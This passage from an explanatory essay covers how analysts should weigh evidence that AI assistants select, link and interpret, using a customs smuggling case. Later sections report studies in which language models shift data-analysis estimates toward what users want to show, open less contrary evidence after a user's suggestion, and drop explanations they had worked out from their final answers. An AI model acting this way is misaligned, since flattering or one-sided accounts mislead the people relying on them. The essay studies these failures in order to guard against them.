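These calculations also assume that the analyst had a particular broker in mind. An assistant may instead compare the company with a whole watchlist. With 50 brokers on the list, a company unrelated to any of them still has a 74% chance of a three-link path to at least one, if the paths are independent. Even if every smuggler has such a path, the likelihood ratio is at most 1.35, and a 10% suspicion rises only to 13%. The same path would be fairly strong evidence if the analyst had named that broker in advance, so the analyst needs to know how many names and paths the assistant tried.

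Ranking the paths to a single broker can mislead in a similar way. An unrelated company has about 24 five-link paths to him. Suppose one in 20 of these chance paths runs entirely through people and firms that look suspicious. If the assistant ranks paths by how suspicious they look, there is a 70% chance that the top path is one of these. An analyst who sees only that path may take it for a one-in-20 coincidence, when the search was likely to find one like it.

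### Uncertain links and mistaken identity

So far every link has been correct, but many links in a real network are based on guesses, like the dismissed driver's belief that the freight company once supplied a drone maker. If a chain has four links, each 80% likely to be correct, and their errors are independent, the probability that the whole chain is correct is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. For ten such links, it is about 11%.

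A score based on the weakest link would hide this. If it used probabilities, it would give both the four-link chain and the ten-link chain 80%. It would also rank a chain of four 80% links above a chain with three 95% links and one 70% link, although the second is more likely to be entirely correct (60% compared with 41%). The published methods score similarity between documents, so they don't make exactly this mistake, but a good coherence score doesn't show whether the whole chain is likely to be correct either.

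Links in a chain can share a source of error. If all four links come from one informant who is 80% likely to be telling the truth, the chain is about 80% likely to be correct. That is higher than the 41% for independent links, but the analyst is relying on one person for what looks like four separate pieces of evidence.

Mistaken identity is an especially damaging error. Suppose a name and birth year fit only one person in 100,000. In a country of five million people, 50 will fit, so without other information a match has a 2% chance of being the right person. Spelling differences add to the problem, because software that tolerates them to catch real matches will also accept more false ones.

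Police make such errors even without software. In 2004, Philippine police arrested Uttoh Buddiman because they thought he was Ottoh Hapikin, a commander in the militant group Abu Sayyaf with a million-peso reward on his head. Buddiman belonged to a government militia, according to *Man mistaken by police as Abu Sayyaf freed* (2004). The police had watched him for a month, which presumably showed them where he went but did little to establish whether he was Hapikin. MyJoyOnline reported that Kenyan police mistakenly arrested a journalist named Gaitho in the same week that they accused Francis Gaitho, a social media influencer, of posting the wrong man's details as those of a murder suspect.

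In a network, one false match affects many people besides the two who share a name. If the software merges two people who each have 30 contacts, with none in common, every contact of the first appears to be two links from every contact of the second, which creates 900 false connections. A search that prefers short paths will tend to rank these connections near the top. A link on the assistant's top-ranked path may therefore be more likely to be wrong than a link picked at random from the same data.

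Coscia and colleagues acknowledge that AgentK can merge or separate relationships incorrectly, and that these errors carry over into its summaries. When a fluent sentence about the company and the broker contains a false match, the analyst may have no reason to suspect that one name refers to two people.

### Why a coherent chain is convincing

People who read a coherent chain feel they understand events better. Shahaf and Guestrin showed 18 people pairs of news articles and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how well they knew a story linking each pair. The participants then read chains from several methods, without knowing which method had produced each one, and estimated how their answer had changed. Shahaf and Guestrin's system closed more of the gap in understanding than the other methods for every story except the Enron scandal.

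The researchers measured how well people felt they understood, not whether they had reached a correct conclusion. That is a reasonable way to test a tool for news readers, but a smooth chain between two unrelated events could presumably produce the same feeling.

Coherence would still be useful evidence if false or one-sided chains were much less coherent. *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (Keith-Norambuena, Rojas-Córdova et al., 2026) tested how much coherence a chain loses when someone chooses the point it should support. The study used 418 news articles, mostly from US sources, on the 2021 protests in Cuba. At each step, the software picked the five articles that best followed the current one, and a small language model ranked them by how well their titles would advance an agenda, such as "Cuban regime violently suppressing protesters". Two stronger models then scored the finished chains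 out of ten.

Steered chains averaged 6.19 for coherence and unsteered ones 6.33, a 2.2% difference that few readers would notice. But steering changed many of the articles. In one example, the steered and unsteered chains shared only a quarter to a half of their combined articles. An analyst couldn't have told from a chain's coherence whether anyone had steered it.

The effect on the argument was smaller, with average support for the agenda rising only from 4.48 to 4.80. In a smaller test, a more detailed prompt raised support from 4.04 to 5.07 without reducing coherence. The prompt defined what it meant for an article to fit the agenda and made the model reason step by step. A stronger model that read whole articles instead of titles might raise support further. The judges were also language models, and they agreed only moderately about coherence, so these results at most suggest how human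 readers would respond.

The software failed when the articles contained too little supporting evidence. Chains meant to show that the Cuban government was popular, or that the protests were losing momentum, scored between 2.2 and 2.5 for support. Keith-Norambuena and colleagues call this "a feature, not a limitation", because it means steering can't fabricate a case. This offers some protection, but it depends on which documents are in the collection. A chain meant to show that the government was popular would score badly in a collection of hostile coverage, even if the government were popular. And when the documents support several accounts, as the freight company's records support both smuggling and duty evasion, the software can build a coherent chain for each.

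People can build a misleading story from true items without an AI's help. To demonstrate AgentK, Coscia and colleagues describe a fictional detective, Betty, who investigates the same invented kidnapping that the VisPile analysts worked on. She learns that police questioned Edvard Vann, a security guard at the victims' company, because his name resembled those of known members of a protest movement. She then finds that the movement's symbol was Juliana Vann, a girl who died from contaminated water, and treats this as his motive. The company's chief executive missed the board meeting during which the kidnapping happened, and he had made $1.96 billion from a share sale. Betty concludes that the guard carried out the kidnapping and the chief executive organised it.

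The demonstration gives no evidence that Edvard and Juliana Vann were related. The police's interest in Edvard and his supposed motive both rest on his surname, so Betty has counted one weak clue twice. Contestants who analysed a fuller version of the data in 2014, with emails and car records, often suspected a different employee, Isia Vann. Betty could open the source of every item, but she would only confirm that the police had questioned one Vann and that another had died. Coscia and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that a language model might infer a plausible motive that no document supports, but in their demonstration Betty infers one without the model's help.

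A motive, an inside man and a mastermind make her theory feel more complete, but each is another claim that has to be true. People sometimes judge a detailed story more probable than one of its own parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

Readers also find it hard to tell what a chain emphasises and why. Shahaf and Guestrin let users give extra weight to chosen words, for example to focus a chain about the O.J. Simpson trial on DNA evidence. In a pilot test, people compared chains from before and after such a change and correctly named at least one of the responsible words 63% of the time, but an analyst who sees only one chain can't make that comparison.

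### When a link is strong evidence

Some links are strong evidence. Suppose the freight company and the broker's firm gave the same private mobile number when they registered. If 10% of pairs of firms that secretly work together share a number, and only one in 100,000 unrelated pairs does, the likelihood ratio is 10,000. The shared number would then raise the probability that the two firms work together from 10% to 99.9%.

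Errors in the records limit how strong such evidence can be. If typing mistakes and wrongly merged records make one unrelated pair in 1,000 appear to share a number, the likelihood ratio falls to about 100 and the probability to 92%. Opening both registrations to check the number would be worthwhile. Even a confirmed match shows only that the firms are connected, and they may work together to evade duty or for lawful reasons.

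The best way to judge a path is to check how common it is among similar innocent companies. The analyst could run the same search on 100 freight companies from the same ports that investigators have already cleared. If most of them have a four-link path to the broker, the path is very weak evidence. If none does, the true rate among innocent companies is probably below 3%. If 90% of real partners still have such a path, the likelihood ratio would then be at least 30, and a 10% suspicion would rise to 77% or more.

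The analyst can also remove hubs from the network and see whether the path survives. Several separate paths are better evidence than one, and AgentK's option to pick the paths least like the others could help find them. But paths that look different may still pass through the same record that wrongly merges different people, or depend on the same informant.

The kind of connection in each link also matters. If one company owns a second and the second owns a third, the first can control the third. A payment that passes through four accounts within a week, in nearly the same amount each time, may show that the first account holder was paying the last. But a man who rents out a warehouse and sits on a charity board doesn't pass anything from his tenant to the general who sits on the board with him. That chain is as long as the trail of payments and could be just as accurate, but it gives the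 analyst almost no reason to think that the freight company works for the broker.

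## What can an analyst conclude from evidence that someone else selected?

Five suspicious documents about the freight company are strong evidence if they are the only five anyone looked at, but they may be no evidence at all if an assistant picked them out of a large archive because they looked suspicious. The documents are the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know something about how the assistant chose them to judge how strong the evidence is.

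### Five items out of forty

Suppose the archive holds 40 independent items that bear on whether the company is smuggling weapons parts. Twenty of them, such as a wrong weight on a shipment to the foreign customer, each double the odds of smuggling. The other 20, such as a declaration that matches the port scale exactly, each halve the odds. These cancel out, so an analyst who starts with a 10% probability of smuggling and reads everything still ends at 10%.

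The assistant shows five items of the first kind. Odds of 1 to 9, doubled five times, become 32 to 9, and the analyst is now 78% sure that the company is smuggling.

The analyst's mistake was to treat the five items as if they had turned up by chance. The correct likelihood ratio takes the search into account:

P(the search finds five suspicious items, if smuggling) / P(the search finds five suspicious items, if not)

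Suppose each item has a two-in-three chance of being suspicious if the company is smuggling, and a one-in-three chance if it isn't. A suspicious item then doubles the odds that the company is smuggling, and a reassuring one halves them, as before. The assistant looks for suspicious items and shows the first five it finds.

| Items searched | Chance of finding five, if smuggling | Chance of finding five, if not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of smuggling |
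|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 0.4% | 32 | 78% |
| 10 | 92% | 21% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 85% | 1.2 | 12% |
| 40 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 1.0 | 10% |

The analyst sees the same screen in all four rows. An analyst who knows that the assistant searched 40 items, and would have found five suspicious ones either way, keeps their estimate at about 10%.

Some evidence is still informative when it has been selected this way. Perhaps half of all smugglers have an archived email about hiding missile parts, compared with one in 1,000 lawful companies. Finding such an email has a likelihood ratio of 500, which raises a 10% probability of smuggling to 98%. This holds however hard the assistant searched, because the figures describe whole archives. Wrong weights are weaker evidence, because a thorough search would find a few at almost any freight company.

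### When silence is evidence

Economists studied salesmen to work out how people should treat evidence they know was selected. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a seller who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check or because the law forbids it. Milgrom proves that if the buyer is rational and can tell when something is missing, the seller will disclose everything that matters to the purchase, including the product's faults.

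Suppose each seller's product has an inspection score from 1 to 10, with all scores equally common. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 9, and a 5 on average, so sellers with a 6, 7, 8 or 9 do better by showing their scores too. The remaining silent sellers have an average of 3, so those with a 4 or 5 also show their scores. This continues until only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show their scores, and buyers assume that any silent seller has a 1. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, made essentially the same argument, as Milgrom acknowledges.

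Milgrom's argument would largely protect analysts from an AI assistant's selection of evidence if its conditions held. Disclosure has to be free and truthful, and the buyer has to know which way the seller wants to sway the buyer and be able to detect withholding. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no customs analyst can do with an archive too large to read.

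Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, which is closer to the case of an assistant with five places on the screen. The seller shows the most favourable facts that fit, and the buyer assumes that nothing withheld is better than the weakest fact shown. An analyst could reason the same way about an assistant known to show the most suspicious items first. If the fifth item is just a wrong goods code, nothing left in the archive is more suspicious than that. If the assistant fills only three of the five places, there are no other suspicious items, and the remaining 37 point towards innocence.

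A seller's silence is weaker evidence of a bad product when the seller may have nothing to disclose. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that a seller whose product test is occasionally inconclusive announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, because a buyer can't distinguish a bad result from an inconclusive one. If half of 100 products are good and a fifth of the tests on each kind are inconclusive, 60 sellers stay silent, and 10 of them have good products. A silent seller's product therefore has a 17% chance of being good, compared with zero if every test were conclusive. An assistant that shows nothing in the freight company's favour may similarly have found nothing, failed to read the relevant files, or never looked.

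People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders correctly predicted how receivers would act, and they withheld information accordingly.

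### Persuading a reader who knows the rules

Someone who controls the evidence can influence even a perfectly rational reader without hiding anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) demonstrates this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants if an investigation always revealed the truth.

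The prosecutor can win more convictions by choosing a less precise investigation. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Each of these 60 defendants is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor has reported every result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. Yet the judge decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, which is no better than acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence.

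In this kind of case, the largest share of people the prosecutor can get convicted is

prior probability of guilt / probability at which the judge convicts

which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. In the customs office, suppose 10% of companies are smuggling and analysts recommend a raid at 50%. A designer who wanted as many raids as possible could get 20 out of 100 companies raided, with an alert that picks out all ten smugglers and ten lawful firms. If analysts need only 25% certainty to open an investigation, the designer could get 40 investigated. The lower the bar for action, the more scope there is for this kind of design.

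An assistant's position differs from the prosecutor's in some ways. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't hide or distort the result once it is known, but the assistant in the freight case hides 35 of 40 items. They also assume that the prosecutor knows the judge's starting beliefs, while a software company may know little about what a customs analyst believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) relaxes this second assumption with an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know how often defendants are guilty, and still finds optimal investigations when guilt and innocence are the only possibilities. A harder condition to meet is that people understand how the information they receive comes about, which is how Kamenica (2019) describes the theory's audience in a later review. An analyst using a commercial assistant usually doesn't understand this.

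The theory does provide a useful check. A rational reader's estimates can rise or fall in any one case, but they must average out to the prior. If an assistant shows five suspicious items about every company, and analysts take them at face value, they will estimate a 78% chance of smuggling for each of the 100 companies, although only ten are smuggling. An agency that knows roughly how common smuggling is could compare that rate with its analysts' average estimate. A large gap would show that something is wrong with the evidence or how analysts weigh it, even if nobody could tell which companies they had misjudged.

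### Persuasion by interpretation

An assistant can also steer an analyst by explaining facts the analyst already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a persuader who can't change or hide data but can propose a way to read it. The receiver accepts the proposed reading if it makes the data more probable than the receiver's own reading does.

Their example is an investor considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially treats every chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If the chance has been the same all along, three successes in five attempts imply a 57% chance for the next company. The entrepreneur says that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which implies an 80% chance. This reading also fits the results better, giving their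 sequence a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% for a constant chance. An investor who picks the better-fitting reading will therefore choose the entrepreneur's, even if nothing changed.

The freight company's shipping records could mislead in the same way. Two correct weights followed by three wrong ones would suggest a 57% chance that the next is wrong, or 80% if the assistant says that the company changed its methods after the second shipment. A change at that point fits the records five times as well as no change, but the assistant chose the date after seeing the weights. The change could have come after any of the first four shipments, and averaged over those four dates, a change fits only 2.3 times as well as no change. An analyst who thinks such changes are uncommon should still conclude that there probably wasn't one.

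Persuasion has limits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that an interpretation that fits the data well makes the data unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Nobody can use one successful free throw to prove that a basketball player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. An assistant would have the same difficulty using one mistyped goods code to prove that an arms network exists.

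But more data doesn't necessarily help the analyst. A persuader can claim that something changed at more points in a long, erratic record, and does best when the data is in fact mostly noise. The persuader also does better with private messages suited to each person than with one public message. An assistant that answers every analyst separately can give a cautious analyst and a suspicious one different readings of the weights, and the two may never compare them.

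Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to a persuader who supplies interpretations without knowing what the receiver will see. Before an inspection of the freight company's warehouse, an assistant might suggest that finding weapons parts would prove smuggling and that finding none would mean somebody had warned the company. An analyst who accepted both interpretations would become more suspicious whatever the inspectors found. This breaks the rule that the analyst's possible estimates after the inspection, weighted by their probability, must average out to the estimate before it. Writing down in advance what each result would mean could expose the inconsistency.

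Some of this theory's assumptions fit analysts better than others. It assumes that receivers don't come up with readings of their own, which is too pessimistic about experienced investigators, though less so late in a case. It also assumes that they judge a reading only by how well it fits the facts, without asking how common such situations are. Analysts with reliable figures on smuggling can take that into account. Two other assumptions seem realistic. One is that receivers don't discount a reading because of who supplied it, and analysts have little reason to discount one from software that appears to have no stake in the case. The other is that receivers don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose a reading after seeing the facts. A language model can make that choice in seconds, using the whole archive.

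### When nobody knows the selection rule

Milgrom's buyer knows that the seller wants to sell, but an assistant may leave things out without having any aim. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a task omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise mention, especially inconspicuous ones unrelated to the task. An analyst who asks for signs of smuggling may therefore hear nothing about a faulty port scale, even though no one meant to hide it.

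An analyst who doesn't know which way an assistant's selection is biased doesn't know which way to correct for it. An assistant might show the analyst five items about a company suspected of smuggling, all of them suspicious. If the assistant looks for suspicious items, the five mean very little. If it shows reassuring items whenever it can find any, it must have found none, and the company is almost certainly smuggling.

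An analyst who doesn't know how the assistant selected the evidence can still draw a conclusion by giving each possible selection rule a probability. Suppose the analyst starts out 90% sure that the assistant picks its five items at random from the archive, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it looks for suspicious ones. All five items turn out to be suspicious. Random picking would produce this result 13% of the time if the company is smuggling and 0.4% of the time if it isn't. An assistant that looks for suspicious items would produce it almost every time in either case. The result is therefore evidence about the assistant as well as the company. With both rules included, the likelihood ratio is 2.1, which raises the probability of smuggling from 10% to only 19%.

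Even an analyst who is 99% sure that the assistant picked at random should end up only 53% confident, instead of 78%. A small doubt about the selection rule makes one-sided evidence much weaker, because a biased rule would produce such evidence. However, someone deliberately steering the assistant could make it look fairer by including one or two reassuring items.

### How people judge one side of a case

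While the calculations describe what a careful reader should do, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested what people do when they know they have heard only one side. They gave 137 students at San Jose State University six short legal cases, in areas such as false arrest and child custody. Some students read the background and both sides' arguments. The others read the background alone or with one side's arguments. Everyone then estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff.

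The researchers made the task about as easy as they could. They reminded students at each case that the jurors had seen more than they had, and the arguments were predictable and added no facts to the background. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, while those who had read only the defendant's expected 9.5 and those who had read both sides expected 11.3.

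Students who read only one side's arguments were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for these students and 11.1 for those who had read both sides. The difference is small, but people with less information should have given wider ranges. The estimates of students who read one side were no more accurate than those of students who read both, and in the plaintiff-only group they were less accurate.

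The bias grew when the arguments were longer and were delivered by a person. Another 203 students watched videos of actors playing lawyers, who spoke for nearly four minutes per side. Those who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer expected 12.6 votes for the plaintiff, and those who saw only the defendant's expected 7.7. The gap was almost five votes, compared with under three in the written version. A fluent summary from an AI assistant probably has an effect between the two.

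The arguments added no new facts, so Brenner and colleagues were measuring something close to persuasion by interpretation. The effect was largest when both sides had strong arguments and the jury split almost evenly. This is worrying for intelligence work because analysts spend most of their time on cases that are hard to decide. The experiment probably understates the problem in casework. A lawsuit has two named sides, so a student who has read the plaintiff's arguments knows that the defendant's are missing. A customs analyst with five suspicious documents may not realise that there is another side to read.

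### Why people ignore what they don't see

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) used numbers instead of legal arguments, so that every estimate had a correct answer. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants at the University of Bonn had to estimate their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every number on the side they had guessed, adding numbers from the other side only if needed to show at least three. This resembles an assistant that looks for more evidence of what the analyst already suspects.

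In one task, a participant who guessed high saw four of six numbers: 150, 150, 110 and 110. These average 130, but the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, where the possible values average 70, so the best estimate of the average of all six was 110. A control group saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one. The median estimate was 110 in the control group and 120 among participants who had to work out the hidden numbers themselves.

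Enke described each estimate as a mixture:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × average of the visible numbers

χ runs from 0 for someone who allows fully for the hidden numbers to 1 for someone who ignores them. Across eight such tasks, the 74 participants with hidden numbers had a χ 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the 38 in the control group. Enke paid participants for accuracy, so those with hidden numbers earned less from their estimates, an expected €6.33 compared with €10.32 for the control group.

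The average combines two very different groups. Among participants who answered consistently, 87% either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely, and hardly any made a consistent partial correction. If customs analysts behave like this, most who see the five suspicious items will either stay near 10% or go to 78%, rather than become moderately overconfident. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants who saw two other people's estimates mostly kept their own, though a disagreement this large might prompt analysts to compare their reasoning.

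Enke concludes that the hidden numbers often didn't come to participants' minds. Difficult arithmetic doesn't explain their errors, since almost 80% gave the right answer when he asked them directly for the average of numbers drawn from above or below 100. They also had to pass a test on how the computer chose what to show before they could begin. In another version, the computer showed four of eight numbers at random, so there was no selection to correct for. Participants should have assumed that the four hidden numbers averaged 100, but many ignored them here too.

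Harder calculations made this worse. Enke compared versions in which every hidden number was a 70 if the participant had guessed high. People ignored the hidden numbers more when the visible ones were awkward, such as 104, 114 and 148, than when they were all 130. They also ignored them more when they had six numbers to average than when they had two. The median participant made no error in either of the easier versions. An assistant that fills the screen with detailed records may therefore distract analysts from what is missing, even if every record is relevant.

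Analysts are more experienced than Enke's participants, and their evidence is more than a list of numbers. But they lack his participants' main advantage, an exact description of the selection rule.

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong selection neglect in an investment game where people learned from other people's results. The bias was worse when those people were more sophisticated, and milder when investors' information was more correlated. The first result makes sense if skilled investors turn down more of the bad projects, which leave no results to learn from. A customs office could have the same problem with its records of past raids. If earlier analysts raided only the most suspicious companies, wrong weights in the records will usually have meant smuggling, because nobody followed up the wrong weights at other companies.

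### Getting people to allow for missing evidence

A short question can remove much of the bias. Brenner and colleagues had another 149 students estimate the votes, and asked some of them just beforehand whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than those they had read. The average estimates of plaintiff-only and defendant-only readers differed by 7.1 votes without the question and by 2.7 with it. The students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker, which suggests that they had mostly not thought about the other side, rather than having a low opinion of it.

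Enke got a similar result by telling participants, in a single line of text in the instructions and on the screen, to also pay attention to the numbers they weren't shown. The median χ fell from 0.50 to 0.10, and the average from 0.50 to 0.30. The smaller fall in the average suggests that the hint helped many people but that some still made large errors.

These results seem to conflict with the fault-tree experiment, where a warning that the list was incomplete did little good. Brenner's students also kept their bias even after being told repeatedly that they had seen only one side. The fault-tree warning may have done little good because people had to think of the missing faults without help. Enke's participants could easily work out a likely value for each hidden number once they thought of it, and Brenner's question made students judge the missing arguments.

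The evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they had no repeated feedback, which suggests that enough feedback may help. But Enke told participants the correct answer and their earnings after each of three rounds, and they ignored the hidden numbers just as much afterwards. Analysts rarely get even this much feedback. They may wait years to learn whether a company was smuggling, and if no one raids it, they may never find out.

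How often people make this error also depends on what the screen shows. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) argues that selection neglect is most likely when nothing in the data reminds people of what is missing, and that clearer reminders should make it less common. An assistant could provide such a reminder by reporting that it had searched 40 items, found 20 suspicious and 20 reassuring, and was showing five of the suspicious ones. The customs analyst could get back to 10% from those counts alone. But the counts would still come from the assistant, and if it had wrongly sorted a clerical record as suspicious, it would have counted that record in the wrong total. An independent sample of the items it didn't show would help test the counts.

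## Why would an assistant select badly if nobody intends it to?

An assistant that slightly favours one kind of evidence at several steps can turn a balanced archive into a one-sided case. The same 40 items, 20 suspicious and 20 reassuring, together leave the probability of smuggling at 10%. The assistant finds documents, chooses which to open, and then decides which to mention. If it keeps 90% of the suspicious items and 70% of the reassuring ones at each step, about 15 suspicious and 7 reassuring items reach the analyst. The seven reassuring items make the selection look fair, but if each suspicious item doubles the odds and each reassuring one halves them, as before, an analyst who takes the selection at face value ends up 97% sure that the company is smuggling.

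### Search that favours agreement

When software searches by meaning, how closely a document matches the query depends much more on its subject than on which side it takes. *MOLDCAST* (Banerjee and Usbeck, 2026) illustrates this with three sentences about a town's population. The first gives it as 1,200, the second says the same in different words, and the third gives it as 1,400. The software places all three close together because they are about the same thing, even though the third contradicts the other two.

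The test used real Wikipedia edits that had changed a fact, most often a number. Each query reworded one version of an edited sentence, and the software had to rank the version that contradicted the query above the one that agreed with it. Ordinary similarity search did so for only 1.2% of 3,932 queries.

The test was hard by design, since every query paraphrased the sentence that agreed with it. But an analyst does something similar by typing a suspicion as a statement, such as "the company under-declares its cargo". Ranking the contradicting document second does no harm when there are only two documents. If 50 reports repeat the suspicion and one contradicts it, a screen that shows five results may show only reports that agree.

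The preference for agreement is much weaker when the query doesn't take a side. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite documents so that each one denied a claim it had originally supported. They then compared search models' scores for the two versions on a query about the general topic. Two models that search by meaning, from Qwen and Jina, scored the original higher 56% and 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Similarity search therefore seems to favour text that resembles the query, and barely distinguishes a claim from its denial.

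Asking for the other side doesn't reliably help. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested three search models on finding arguments for or against a claim, as instructed. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were from the wrong side. If each side had equally many arguments, a model unaffected by the instruction would have an error rate of 50%. Extra training cut the error to 2%, but on another set of arguments it more than doubled the share of results on the wrong topic, from 5.6% to 12.9%. Adding a second model to re-rank the results, a common way to improve search, raised the error back up to 35.3%.

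Banerjee and Usbeck propose a different repair, which adds a second term to the score:

score = similarity + α × clash

The clash is large when two texts give different values for the same detail, and α sets how much this counts. The method ranked contradictions above agreeing sentences three times as often as the previous specialised method did. It appears to work largely by recognising numbers, so it would handle conflicting declared weights better than a witness's denial.

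A search model's general knowledge can also affect the ranking. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) compared pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they gave to a query. In all eight search models tested, the more strongly a model expected one answer, the more it favoured the sentence containing it (correlations of 0.21 to 0.52). The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence with the expected answer described a different relationship from the one in the query. The tests used single template sentences and only cases where the model expected one of the answers, so the effect could be smaller in a real archive. Still, a customs analyst searching for suppliers to drone makers may see documents about well-known suppliers ahead of the one that names an obscure supplier.

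### Agreement with the analyst

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with the view that a user's wording reveals. One likely cause is training on human ratings. If raters sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations, the training rewards models for detecting what a user hopes to hear.

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether this affects data analysis. They gave 14 models an invented dataset of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had gone through a merger that raised prices in some departments. In some requests, the user asked the model to determine the effect on prices. In others, the user wrote "I want to show" that hospitals raised prices, or that they didn't. The data was always the same, but Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no increase. The models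 that were most accurate under neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most, and newer models tended to be both more accurate and less stable.

A user who asks a model to "show" something may want the best case for it. Allen and Peterson answer that a model could present its findings charitably without changing the estimate. That seems right for intelligence work, where an analyst may ask for help building a case against the freight company and then use the answer to judge whether there is a case at all.

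The user's wording can also change what a model finds. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built small collections of invented documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and some a wrong one. Models had to search the collection, open documents and answer the question. In some runs, the user suggested the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check.

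| Model | Fall in accuracy after the wrong suggestion | Main point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | Searches returned less contrary evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | Searches returned less contrary evidence |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | Model left contrary evidence unopened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | Model opened contrary evidence but answered wrongly |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | Model opened contrary evidence but answered wrongly |
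| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 points | Model opened contrary evidence but answered wrongly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

When the user suggested a name, Luna opened a document that contradicted the user in about one run in five, compared with three in four when the user suggested nothing. An analyst would see an answer backed by real documents, with no sign that a neutral question would have turned up others. Sycophancy may not be the whole explanation, because Luna often included the suggested name in its keyword searches, which returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu could not separate the two effects.

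A model's release date is a poor guide to how it will behave. The newest Claude models in this test held firm, while GPT-5.6, also from 2026, did worse than several older models. The Claude models may still give way in other settings, because a user who asks for a check is inviting correction. Claude Opus 4.5 gave way when Allen and Peterson's users said what they wanted to show. An agency would have to test its own assistant with the kinds of questions its analysts ask.

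An agency also needs to test the instructions it gives its assistant. When Xiao and Yu told models to search for evidence against their leading answer, accuracy after a wrong suggestion rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence under the same instruction, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

An assistant that retains earlier conversations may have a record of an analyst's view even when the latest question is neutral. An essay in The Scholarly Kitchen warns that such a system can start choosing evidence and counterarguments to fit a frame it has learned from the user. It cites a 2026 study, based on two weeks of conversations from 38 people, in which a condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase in agreement for three of the five models. A month of questions about weapons smuggling could give the customs analyst's assistant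 such a profile.

### Short lists of familiar explanations

A language model learns which words usually follow others, so the explanations it offers most readily tend to be those that people often write about. This is useful when the cause is common, but less so when a case looks like smuggling and the real cause is something few people have written about, such as a badly calibrated scale on one quay.

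In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models come up with explanations. They took 988 cases from published work, including US accident investigations and engineers' accounts of computer failures, and removed the conclusions. Fifteen models then proposed hypotheses, and another model compared these in pairs. That model's overall ranking closely matched that of human experts.

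Weaker models often offered a few familiar ideas even when the facts supported more. When a judge compared hypotheses for quality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 71% of its comparisons and Kimi K2.5 won only 9%. Hypotheses taken from the original experts' documents won 58%, so the best models did better than the published work. Kimi K2.6 also won 58%, and the GLM and MiniMax families improved from one version to the next. But a model can write a list that the judge rates highly and still leave out the true cause.

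The models could also work through a library of 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The library raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by almost 60, on a scale where the strongest and weakest models were more than 300 points apart. Some models worked out several explanations and then dropped most of them from the final answer. In the freight case, the assistant could likewise think of duty evasion and then leave it out. The analyst might recover it by asking for the intermediate notes.

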